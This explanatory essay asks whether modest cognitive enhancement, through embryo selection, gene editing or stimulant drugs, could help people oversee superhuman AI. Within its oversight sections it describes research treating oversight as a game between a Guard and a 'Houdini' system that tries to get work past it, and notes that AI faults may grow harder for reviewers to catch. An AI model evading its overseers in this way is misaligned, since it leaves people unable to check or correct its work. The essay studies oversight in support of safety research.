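# Whether human enhancement within the normal range could matter against superhuman AI

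## The question, and the measures needed to answer it

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise the abilities of people who have no illness or injury to treat. Some methods, such as genetic selection of embryos, drugs and brain training, aim to improve mental ability. AI systems outperform the best humans at chess, Go and a growing number of other tasks, while the people who check these systems or study how to make them safe have only ordinary human abilities. If some method raised each of these people's IQs by five points, they might catch more errors in an AI system's work or solve a safety problem sooner. But the gap between humans and AI might be so wide that this gain would make no noticeable difference, and some writers conclude from that possibility that only radical enhancement, or none, makes sense.

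### Moderate and radical enhancement

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, counts any technological intervention that increases an unimpaired capacity as enhancement, whether or not the result stays within the normal range for the species. Education and mental training are only loosely technological, but they belong in the comparison because they are other ways to pursue the same gains.

Blackford takes the distinction between moderate and radical enhancement from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it raises a person's important traits and capacities "to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", and radical if it raises them "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". His examples of radical enhancement, from an earlier book, are capacities that dramatically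 exceed Albert Einstein's intellect, the sprinter Usain Bolt's speed or the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. Genetic modification that made somebody about as good as today's elite athletes would be moderate.

The boundary of moderate enhancement is unclear. Blackford leaves open the case of a drug-assisted sprinter who runs 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, because clear cases, such as a person who runs like a cheetah, are enough for his argument. The question about five IQ points also concerns a clear case, since a gain of that size is moderate wherever anyone draws the line.

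Agar classes an enhancement as moderate, or "within the human range", by the level a person reaches, not by the size of the gain. A treatment that took someone of average ability to Einstein's level would still count as moderate, even though the gain would be enormous and far beyond anything now available. The gains that researchers can estimate today are mostly small.

### What an IQ point measures

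Test designers scale IQ scores so that those of a reference sample form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD is the usual measure of how widely a population's scores vary. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the mean, between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. Researchers report trial results in the same unit. An effect size of 0.2 means that the treated group finished 0.2 SD ahead of the untreated group, or 3 points on an IQ scale.

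An IQ score is therefore a place in a ranking. Going from 100 to 105 moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Going from 130 to 135 moves a person from a score that about one in 44 people exceed to one that about one in 100 exceed. Neither change measures how much more the person can do. In *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of a method for diagnosing learning disabilities, Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) argue that IQ scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they rank people but equal gaps in points need not correspond to equal differences in ability. Similarly, the runner who finishes second in a race may be a tenth of a second behind the winner or a full minute.

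The ranking also applies only to one population at one time. Raw performance rose through most of the twentieth century, so publishers have had to periodically restandardise their tests on a new sample and set its average back to 100. If a drug raised everyone's ability by the equivalent of five points, the next restandardisation would erase the gain from the scores, but people would still be able to do whatever the drug had made possible.

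An IQ point has no agreed meaning for a machine. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) describe a program of about 960 lines from a third-year undergraduate project in 2003. It had a list of 25,143 words and some routines for spotting arithmetic progressions, Fibonacci numbers and similar patterns, and it guessed at random on the kinds of question its author had left out. It still beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests, though nobody considered it intelligent. Number-series questions are informative about people because a person who answers them well usually reasons well about other things too, but nothing guarantees that this is true of a program. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that there is no reference population of machines, hence no "average" machine to score 100, and that a programmer can build a machine that fails the easy questions and passes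 the hard ones.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state the same difficulty in the language of measurement theory. A standard model treats a person's answer to question *i* as

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the hidden trait, α_i is a baseline for the question, λ_i is the strength with which the answer depends on the trait, and ε_i is noise. Test designers estimate α and λ from human answers. A score carries over to a new group only if members of that group who have a given level of the trait answer in the same pattern as everyone else with that level, a condition called measurement invariance. Without evidence for it, a language model's IQ score is like the reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, to use the comparison that Sühr and colleagues offer: the device returns a number,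 but the arm has no pulse.

Nobody can therefore subtract a researcher's IQ from an AI system's IQ to find how many points enhancement must add. Comparisons between people and machines must use tasks that both can attempt.

### Matching AI, overseeing it, and solving problems beforehand

Which tasks matter depends on what the enhancement is for. One aim is to match AI systems at tasks such as writing programs or proving theorems. Enhancement then has to close the gap between people and machines, which developers keep widening by improving the machines. Another aim is to oversee AI systems by judging whether their work is correct and safe, and the ability needed for that depends on how hard the work is to judge. People might also want enhancement to help them solve safety problems before AI becomes superhuman. The ability they need then depends on how hard the problems are and how much time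 is left, not on how well any machine performs.

A gain too small to help people match an AI system can still help them check its work or build safeguards. Suppose a programmer reviews code from an AI system that writes in an hour what would take her a month. An enhancement that let her write it in 29 days would not help her keep up. But if it also let her find seven of every ten serious faults in the system's code instead of six, the number she misses would fall by a quarter, from four in ten to three. Or suppose she is building an automatic fault-finder, and the enhancement lets her finish it in eleven months instead of twelve. If the system that needs it goes into use during the twelfth month, the fault-finder will be ready in time only because of the enhancement.

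These numbers are invented, and real gains may be quite different. The rate of six in ten may also fall as AI systems improve and their remaining faults become subtler. A reviewer would then need a gain just to maintain that rate.

### Ratings and the size of a gap

For tasks that have winners and losers there is a scale that people and machines can share. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for chess, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The gap between two players' ratings gives the score that the weaker one can expect per game:

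expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A player 100 points behind can expect 0.36, one 200 points behind 0.24, one 400 points behind 0.09, and one 800 points behind 0.01.

The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a printed table instead of the formula. In its regulations (FIDE, 2023), a 400-point gap gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.08. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the table. The regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one". Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within the game and pool of players that produced them. The formula cannot convert IQ points into Elo points.

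A modest gain in rating adds less to a player's expected score when the opponent is much stronger. A player who improves by 100 Elo points against an opponent 200 points stronger goes from an expected score of 0.24 to 0.36, or twelve more points in a hundred games. Against an opponent 800 points stronger, the same improvement takes the expected score from 0.010 to 0.017, less than one extra point in a hundred games. The ratio of points won to points lost rises by a factor of 10^(100/400), or about 1.8, in both cases, but against the much stronger opponent it starts so close to zero that the increase is still tiny.

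Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, carry the formula over from chess to oversight. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", the system that tries to get something past it, and they rate every AI model separately in each role. They then model how a player's general ability g turns into skill at a particular oversight game. Below some floor g₁ extra ability changes nothing, since the player cannot play at all (the average toddler wins no chess games). Above some ceiling g₂ it changes nothing either, because the player already plays perfectly, as any competent adult does at tic-tac-toe. In between, skill rises in a straight line:

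skill = skill at the floor + α (g − g₁)

A gain of 100 points in general ability yields 50 points of skill at the game if the slope, α, is 0.5, and 200 points if α is 2. So a modest gain in an overseer's ability could raise their skill at a task a lot or not at all, depending on the slope for that task and where their ability falls relative to the floor and ceiling. The players in these games were all language models, so applying these results to people is an extrapolation.

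### Why checking can be easier than producing

An overseer reads a system's answer or code, runs tests, questions the system, and approves or rejects the result. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), much of the research on the subject uses oversight to produce training signals, so a wrong approval can reward the behaviour that led to a bad answer as well as let that answer through. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably judge a more capable AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues.

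The hope behind these methods is that judging work often takes less ability than doing it. A person who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to check the answer, 83 × 97. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples, such as a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and a large website, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any visitor can quickly see is working.

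Computer scientists have built a theory on this asymmetry. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) draws on proof systems, procedures in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" convinces a weak "verifier" that the output of a hard computation is correct. In debate, a related proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how the debaters reduce a difficult question to a disagreement small enough for the judge to settle. For example, two systems might give different totals for a column of 1,024 figures. The judge asks each for the subtotals of the top and bottom halves. Because the totals differ, the subtotals for at least one half must differ too, and the judge repeats the request for that half. After ten rounds the dispute concerns a single figure, which the judge can look up to identify a wrong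 total without adding up the column.

Much of what overseers want to know is harder to check than a column of figures. John D. Cook's post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that producing a solution proves that one exists, but certifying that none exists is harder because it is difficult to know when one has searched enough. Certifying that a program contains no hidden flaw is difficult for this reason. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* also warns that the framing of evidence can mislead a person even when every item of it is true.

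People also make mistakes when they carry out a check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore bases its guarantees on two separate error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human performs the check incorrectly. Extra ability would most directly affect the second rate, and would change the first only if it also helped people design better checks.

Whether a stronger checker does better seems to depend on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well AI models spotted errors in other models' answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, the checker's advantage in capability had almost no correlation with its success at spotting errors (0.12). On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, the correlation was clearly positive (0.63). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,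 there was no significant trend.

### What each kind of evidence can show

To judge whether a gain of "five points" could matter against superhuman AI, we need to know how large a gain is available, how much it would improve people's actual work, how far ahead of humans AI will be, and when.

Genetic calculations estimate the gain in test scores that parents could expect from choosing among embryos, given assumptions about how well genes predict those scores, but a child needs two decades or more to become a researcher. Trials of drugs, training and education measure gains in adults, who could use them at work immediately. Random assignment lets experimenters attribute the gains to the treatment, but they usually measure test performance, often soon after treatment. Cohort studies, which follow people from an early test score to their later degrees, patents and publications, come closest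 to measuring the value of ability in real research. However, people with different scores also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not show the effect of raising one person's score.

Researchers record how quickly AI systems improve from the level of an ordinary performer to that of the best. The faster they improve, the less time a given human gain keeps anyone ahead. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Chess and Go have long records of how people play after machines overtook them, with ratings for both humans and machines, but these records cover only performance, and nobody in either game has to certify that the engine's moves are safe.

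Experiments on oversight address the second purpose directly by comparing weaker and stronger overseers on the same task. In many, the overseer is a smaller AI model, so applying the results to slightly cleverer humans requires a further inference. Forecasts provide dates, but they are only as good as the forecasters' judgment about an unprecedented technology. Philosophical argument cannot provide any of the quantities, but it can expose assumptions that the quantities would not reveal, such as that enhancement is worth having only if it lets people match AI.

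## Genetic calculations: what embryo selection could add

Embryo selection is the only form of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. A couple having a child by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A company predicts from each embryo's DNA how intelligent the child would be, and the couple chooses which embryo to use. Nobody's DNA is altered. At least one seller presents the service as an answer to AI. "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too," wrote Kian Sadeghi, founder of the American company Nucleus Genomics, in a September 2026 announcement quoted by Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news articles.

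The company's figures for the gain come from mathematical models, not from following selected children as they grow up, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out. The calculation is short, and anyone can redo it to see which assumptions the result depends on.

### How parents select an embryo

An IVF cycle begins with a week or two of hormone injections, which make the ovaries ripen several eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle. An embryologist fertilises them and grows the embryos for five or six days, until each has a hundred cells or more. The embryologist then removes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which would later form the placenta. The embryos go into a freezer while a laboratory reads the DNA of those cells.

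At each of many places in the genome where people differ, the laboratory counts how many copies of a given variant the embryo carries: zero, one or two. It multiplies each count *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results to get the embryo's polygenic score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The weights come from studies of hundreds of thousands of adults who gave a DNA sample and took a cognitive test. A variant gets a positive weight if its carriers did slightly better on average. Almost every weight is tiny, so a useful score takes a great many variants. Nucleus's model uses about 7 million, according to Radar Digital.

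The parents see the embryos ranked by score, and the clinic thaws the one they choose and transfers it to the womb. If no pregnancy follows, they try the next embryo. They can choose only among the combinations of their genes that arose in that cycle, so the gain depends heavily on how much their embryos differ.

### The expected gain

The expected gain in IQ points, compared with picking one of the couple's embryos at random, is

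gain = 15 × r × E(n) / √2

Here n is the number of embryos and E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, SD 1). The highest of five draws is on average 1.16 SDs above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 SDs above it.

The calculation divides by √2 because a couple's embryos are siblings, and siblings differ less than strangers do. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes. If people choose partners without regard to these genes, half of the population's variance in scores lies between families and half within them. The SD is the square root of the variance, so the SD of scores among siblings is 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the population's. The best of five embryos therefore scores 1.16 × 0.71 = 0.82 population SDs above the couple's average.

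Multiplying this lead in score by the coefficient r gives the lead in ability. The coefficient is the difference in ability, in SDs, that goes with a one-SD difference in score between siblings. If r were 1, a lead of 0.82 SDs in score would bring an equal lead in ability, or about 12 IQ points. The main recent estimate of r, discussed below, is 0.448. With that estimate, the gain from five embryos is 15 × 0.448 × 0.82, or about 5.5 points, and the gain from ten is about 7.3.

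| Embryos | E(n) | Gain if the top embryo becomes the child | Gain if half of all transfers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.9 | 10.7 |

Each extra embryo adds less on average than the one before, because it helps only if it beats the best so far, which becomes less likely as the best improves. Going from five embryos to ten adds 1.8 points, while going from ten to twenty adds 1.6 and takes twice as many extra embryos. To double the gain from ten embryos, a couple would need nearly 600. But one IVF cycle rarely yields more than a handful that are fit to transfer, and older women often get one or none.

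The last column of the table accounts for failed implantation, assuming that each transfer has a 50% chance of producing a baby and that the parents work down the ranking until one succeeds. With five embryos, the top-ranked one becomes the child about half the time and the second-ranked one roughly a quarter of the time. In the remaining cases, the child comes from an embryo that is average or worse. This reduces the expected gain from 5.5 points to 3.1. A couple with many embryos loses less, because its second and third choices are still well above the average for its embryos.

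Other departures from the formula reduce the gain. Partners resemble each other in education and probably in the underlying genes, so less than half the variance in scores lies within families. If partners' scores correlated at 0.1, the gain would be about 5 percent smaller. Selecting for a second trait would reduce it more. With five embryos, a couple that gave equal weight to intelligence and to an unrelated score for disease risk would get about 71 percent of the possible gain on each, which for intelligence means 3.9 IQ points instead of 5.5.

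### Where the value of r comes from

A company could get a higher r by comparing unrelated people, but that figure would be misleading. Parents who carry variants associated with high test scores tend to have more schooling and money, and they may raise their children's scores through the home they provide as well as the genes they pass on. Groups with different ancestry may also differ in both their variants and their schools, without one causing the other. Among unrelated people, the score therefore partly predicts these circumstances, which all of a couple's embryos would share. Comparing siblings comes much closer to isolating the effect of the genes, because siblings grow up in the same family and inherit their parents' variants at random.

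Scores for cognitive ability were weak in 2019. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points for a typical cycle with five viable embryos, and about 3 points with ten, according to Freedom Bunker's summary. In the formula above, a gain of 2.5 points from five embryos corresponds to an r of about 0.2. They observed that the gain rises slowly with the number of embryos and much faster with the accuracy of the score. The scores have become more accurate since then.

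The estimate of 0.448 comes from employees of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, who built a new score and published their tests of it in 2026. They built the score without data from siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, so that they could test it on those siblings. They compared 4,642 pairs of them on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. A one-SD difference in score predicted a difference on the test of 0.406 SDs between strangers and 0.355 SDs between siblings. The score therefore kept most of its predictive power within families, although another team reported a larger drop in a different dataset in 2025. Among 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten, who took a longer set of tests, the difference between siblings was 0.363 SDs.

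The Herasight team then corrected these figures for the imprecision of the tests. The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, so luck and tiredness affect the result. Its reliability, meaning the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between people, is about 0.607. The standard correction divides the observed coefficient by the square root of the reliability:

0.355 / √0.607 = 0.456

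The same correction gave about 0.41 for the American children, and pooling both samples gave 0.448, with an error range of roughly 0.40 to 0.50. That range corresponds to a gain of 4.9 to 6.1 points with five embryos.

The correction makes sense here because parents care about a child's ability, not luck on one test, but it raises the result. Without it, the British figure implies 4.4 points from five embryos and 5.8 from ten. The team also estimated general ability from several tests, using a statistical model that does not depend on a single reliability figure, and got about 0.44 in both samples. The correction is therefore probably not badly wrong.

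The score is harder to check. All the authors work for Herasight and own shares in it, and they withheld details of how they built the score because it is a commercial product. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included those details. The editor accepted it, but wrote that outsiders cannot verify the reported predictive power. The team did repeat its analyses with a simpler score that other researchers can rebuild from published data. Those results support the general finding that such scores work within families, but not the specific figure of 0.448.

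### Nucleus's 14 points

Nucleus announced its Vitruvian model on 18 September 2026, and Sadeghi advertised it as able to "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker, the company's technical paper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, and 10.8 points for five. Parents would gain the full gap only if they would otherwise have chosen the lowest-scoring embryo. Compared with choosing at random, they would gain half as much, about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

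The formula reproduces these numbers. Nucleus reports that its score accounts for about 19 percent of the variance in ability between siblings, after correcting for test reliability. Taking the square root of 0.19 gives an r of 0.436. With that r, the gap between the top and bottom embryos, which is twice the gain, is 14.2 points for ten embryos and 10.8 for five. Nucleus seems to have used the same reasoning as everyone else, and its r is very close to Herasight's.

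That agreement is some reassurance, since Herasight entered the market accusing Nucleus of making misleading and unreliable predictions, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* recounts. The same essay put the gain from Herasight's IQ predictor at six to nine points, which the formula would give for about six to twenty embryos. But both companies tested their scores on siblings in the UK Biobank, using the same short reasoning test, so any peculiarity of those volunteers or that test would affect both estimates in the same way. The volunteers were also born between the 1930s and about 1970, and nobody knows whether the same variants will matter as much for children who grow up in the 2030s.

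Better scores could still raise the gain. Nucleus estimates that its score captures about 62 percent of the influence of common genetic variants on cognitive ability. If so, a score that captured all of it would raise r from 0.44 to about 0.55, and the gain from selecting among ten embryos from 7 points to about 9. Including rare variants might raise the gain to 10 points. A single round of selection among ten embryos cannot do much better than that, however much data the companies collect.

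### Can the score pick the best embryo?

On 11 September 2026, a week before the Vitruvian announcement, the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, recommended that Nucleus stop implying in its marketing that it can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. Freedom Bunker reports that the NAD concluded the company had not shown that it can correctly pick the embryo with the highest IQ from a group. According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), an Italian news report, the reviewers reasoned that an average benefit calculated from very large groups does not prove that the test can reliably rank four or five real embryos. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

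The NAD is right about ranking, even on the companies' own numbers. Suppose r is 0.448 and siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, as studies usually find. Siblings' IQs would then vary around the family's average with an SD of about 10.6 points. The score explains a fifth of that variance, and the rest comes from everything else, including the variants it misses and accidents of development and upbringing. Under these assumptions, the top-ranked of five embryos would have become the most intelligent of the five only about 39 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an embryo picked at random. In about three cases out of ten, the selected child would be less intelligent than the average child those parents could expect to have.

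Karavani and colleagues had found the same weakness in real families. In most of the large families they studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest, even though scores predict height better than they predict intelligence.

Poor ranking is still compatible with a real average gain, just as a casino can predict its takings for the year without being able to predict the next spin of the wheel. The wide spread of outcomes may be a good reason for a couple not to pay. But whether selection would produce more highly able people depends on the average over thousands of couples, and the NAD's objection to the advertisements does not bear on that average.

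According to MeteoWeb, Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist at Harvard Medical School, has argued that doctors cannot turn such models into usable clinical choices. His criticism, too, applies mainly to individual cases. It would also apply to the average if the sibling estimates of r were too high, which an independent team with access to the full score could best judge.

Medical bodies have been firmer than the NAD. In December 2025 the ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic embryo screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not yet use. The society would allow it only in research that an ethics committee supervises, according to MeteoWeb, and it considers selection for traits such as height and intelligence to lie outside reproductive medicine. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics said the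 practice has "moved too fast with too little evidence", CBS News reports. These statements concern what doctors should offer patients, and a lack of trials is decisive for that purpose, but they contain no alternative estimate of the gain.

An unresolved worry is that selecting for intelligence might also select for something harmful, since a single variant often affects several traits. MeteoWeb mentions analyses that link genetic selection for success at school to a higher risk of bipolar disorder. The Herasight team looked for such side effects across 20 psychological traits in more than 5,600 American children of European ancestry. Children with higher genetic scores had fewer psychotic-like symptoms, fewer attention problems and slightly fewer autistic traits. The team also left data on years of education out of its score. But it compared children from different families, so better-off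 homes could explain part of the pattern. The children were also nine or ten years old, well below the age when bipolar disorder usually appears.

The benefit would also vary by ancestry. Nearly all the data behind the scores come from people of European ancestry, and a variant that marks a useful stretch of DNA in one population may not do so in another. In the American sample, Herasight's score kept 89 percent of its strength among Hispanic children, 66 percent among African American children and 59 percent among East Asian children, though the sample included only 136 East Asian children. If those ratios also hold within families, a gain of 5.5 points would shrink to about 3.6 for African American parents and 3.2 for East Asian parents.

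### More people in the upper tail

A shift of 7 points leaves most people's lives much the same, but it increases the number of people with very high scores by a surprisingly large proportion. A bell curve falls steeply at its edges, so moving the whole curve slightly to the right puts many more people above a high threshold.

In a population with an average IQ of 100, about 0.13 percent of people exceed 145, which is three SDs above the mean. If the average rises to 107 and the spread stays the same, 145 is only 2.53 SDs above the mean, and about 0.57 percent exceed it, more than four times as many. American clinics produce roughly 100,000 IVF babies a year. If selection raised the average IQ of all these babies from 100 to 107, it would add roughly 430 people a year above that threshold, increasing the number from about 135 to about 570.

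That figure is based on the generous assumptions that every IVF couple in the country selects for intelligence, has ten embryos to choose from and never has a transfer fail. With five embryos, the gain is 5.5 points and the number of extra people falls to about 290. If half of all transfers also fail, the number falls to about 130.

Selection would also narrow the spread slightly, lowering the SD from 15 points to about 14.5, because it discards embryos with low scores. The extreme tail is sensitive to the SD, so even this small change would reduce the number of extra people from 430 to about 300.

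The assumption that these families average 100 has the opposite effect. IVF is expensive, and the people who pay for it tend to have more education than average. If their children would have averaged 110 without selection, about 1 percent would already exceed 145, and a 7-point shift would raise that to 3.1 percent, or about 2,100 more people a year. This assumption about the parents matters more than all the others together.

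About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, and on a normal curve about 4,900 of them would score above 145. An extra 430 would raise that number by about 9 percent. Whether that increase would matter depends on what people with very high scores go on to do, and the additional 430 could not start work until the late 2040s.

None of these gains raises the upper limit of human ability. An additional person with an IQ of 150 is only as able as the people who already score that high. In Agar's terms, even the most fortunate family gets moderate enhancement.

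### Repeated selection

Selection could go further if the winners of one round became the parents of the next. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described how in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Under their proposal, now known as iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would:

1. score a batch of embryos and keep the best;
2. take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs;
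3. combine the sperm and eggs to make a new batch of embryos;
4. repeat until the gains had accumulated, and only then transfer an embryo to a womb.

Shulman and Bostrom supposed that a round might take six months or less. Ten rounds would then take at most five years, while ten ordinary human generations take more than two centuries.

They also calculated how much each kind of selection might raise IQ, assuming that a couple's embryos differ in predicted IQ with an SD of 7.5 points. The scores now on sale give about 4.75, so they were assuming a far better score than anyone has. Choosing the best of ten embryos once would add 11.5 points, the best of a hundred 18.8 and the best of a thousand 24.3. They gave upper limits of 65 points for five rounds of choosing one in ten and 130 points for ten rounds. These were limits rather than estimates because returns would diminish as the useful variants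 became universal among the embryos and left less to select.

If IQ followed a normal curve even at the extremes, the highest score among eight billion people, the top of the human range, would be about 195. An embryo line that started from an average of 100 would have to gain 95 points to reach it. At Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit of 13 points a round, it would get there in the eighth round, and a line that started from parents with IQs of 130 could get there in the fifth. With today's polygenic scores, each round would add at most 7.3 points, and a line that started from 100 would need at least thirteen rounds.

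Five rounds from an average start would therefore produce somebody at or below 165, which is extraordinary but still within the human range. Ten rounds might produce someone well outside it, which would be radical enhancement. An IQ of 230 means only that the embryo has many more favourable variants than any human has had. It has no meaning as a test score, since there is nobody to rank such a person against.

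Most of what the procedure requires does not exist yet. Biologists in Japan have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has reported doing the same with people. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs by transferring the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs, then fertilised them. Only about 9 percent developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

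The scores would also become less accurate with each round. Many of the variants in a polygenic score don't affect ability themselves. They predict it because they lie close to variants that do, and people usually inherit the two together. Every time a sperm or egg forms, the chromosomes exchange segments, which separates some of these pairs. After ten rounds, a laboratory might be selecting partly for variants that no longer predict ability. It would also be crossing the descendants of a few founders with one another, so the embryos would be increasingly likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful recessive variant.

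The calculations also assume that effects keep adding up. Researchers estimate each variant's effect in people of ordinary genetic make-up, and nobody knows whether the ten-thousandth favourable variant helps as much in an embryo that already has nearly all the others. Farm animals give some evidence on both sides. Breeders have taken chickens far beyond their earlier range. At eight weeks, a commercial meat bird of 2005 weighed more than four times as much as one of a 1957 strain, so the additive model clearly worked for weight. But modern meat birds also suffer from lameness and heart failure, because breeders selected for one trait more strongly than the rest of the body could bear.

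### Editing many genes at once

Editing would avoid the rounds of breeding by writing the desired variants directly into an embryo or stem cells. Because each variant has such a small effect, changing intelligence much would require multiplex editing, which alters many places in one genome.

As a rough model, suppose that 10,000 equally common and equally strong variants influence intelligence and together account for 35 percent of the variance in IQ. Each copy of a favourable variant then adds about 0.13 points, and replacing both copies of an unfavourable variant adds about 0.25. A gain of 15 points would take about 60 such replacements, and the 95 points that separate an average person from the edge of the human range would take about 380. Real variants differ in strength, so someone who knew which were strongest could achieve the same gains with fewer replacements.

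Identifying the causal variants is a separate problem. A company that selects embryos does not need to know which variant in a stretch of DNA causes the effect, because it selects or rejects the whole stretch. Editing, however, achieves nothing if it changes an inactive marker and leaves the causal variant alone.

The largest number of edits in a living mammal so far is 69, in pigs that the American company eGenesis edited to make their kidneys suitable for transplant into humans. But 59 of those edits disabled copies of a virus that is scattered through the pig genome, and since the copies are nearly identical, one molecular guide could find them all. Improving intelligence would take hundreds of different edits, each with its own guide and its own chance of changing the wrong place in the genome.

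The company also edited cells in a dish, picked the ones in which the edits had succeeded and cloned pigs from them. Nobody has cloned a human being, so an editor of human embryos has no equally well-tested way to discard failures before a pregnancy begins. In 2020 Zuccaro and colleagues cut a single gene in human embryos with CRISPR, the standard editing tool, and found that the embryos often lost part or all of the chromosome that carried it. Newer tools change single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, which should reduce that danger, but nobody has shown that they can safely make hundreds of changes in a human embryo. The only children known to have been born from edited embryos are the three whom the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in and after 2018. He targeted one gene and did not get the change he intended.

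## Trials in adults: drugs, training and education

Embryo selection cannot help the people who check AI systems today, because they are already adults. They could take a stimulant, practise on a brain-training program or go back to university. Researchers have measured the effects of all three on healthy people, but the quality of the evidence varies. The drug trials assign volunteers at random but usually follow them for only a few hours. The studies of schooling cover more than 600,000 people, but most of them got their extra schooling as children or teenagers.

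### What one dose does to test scores

Healthy people who want to think better mostly take one of three prescription drugs: modafinil, a narcolepsy treatment; methylphenidate (Ritalin), a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD); or dextroamphetamine, an older stimulant. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo. The volunteers were healthy, rested and in their twenties on average. Most took cognitive tests between 90 and 150 minutes after a dose.

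The table gives the effect sizes in SDs. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Ability tested | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Holding back an automatic response | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Replacing old items in memory with new ones | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
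| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | one study only |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Retrieval from long-term memory | 0.15 | one study only | none |

On an IQ scale, where one SD is 15 points, methylphenidate's average gain of 0.21 SD equals about 3 points and modafinil's 0.12 SD about 2. The volunteers took short tests of single abilities, not a full IQ test, so this is only a change of units, not a measured gain in IQ. The conversion may also overstate the drugs' effects, because one SD among the volunteers is less than 15 IQ points if they varied less than the general population, as groups of students usually do.

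Some of the results for single abilities are fragile. Modafinil had a statistically significant effect on one of eight abilities, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. Methylphenidate's effect on automatic responses lost significance when the team left out any one of four studies. Its effects on recall and sustained attention were more robust, and would be useful to somebody who spends the day reading AI-written code if they carried over to that work.

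Dextroamphetamine's average effect on cognition is 0.21, the same as methylphenidate's, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.47. Roberts and colleagues conclude that it does nothing for cognition, but results varied so much between studies that the drug might be useless or might be the best of the three.

The true effects are probably smaller than the averages. The team had to leave out 22 papers that lacked usable figures, and many of those had found no benefit. An earlier meta-analysis, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), pooled methylphenidate with amphetamine across 48 studies and 1,409 people. It found a medium-sized effect on delayed recall, but there were signs that studies with disappointing results on memory had gone unpublished, and it concluded that the effects overall were "probably modest". *Enhancement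 stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect. The researchers found no effect of the drug on any measure, including executive functions, memory and creativity.

Many users are nonetheless sure the drugs help. In a 2010 review, which Roberts and colleagues discuss, Repantis and colleagues concluded that people on these drugs may overrate their own performance. That could damage oversight, because a reviewer who feels unusually sharp may approve work she would otherwise have read twice.

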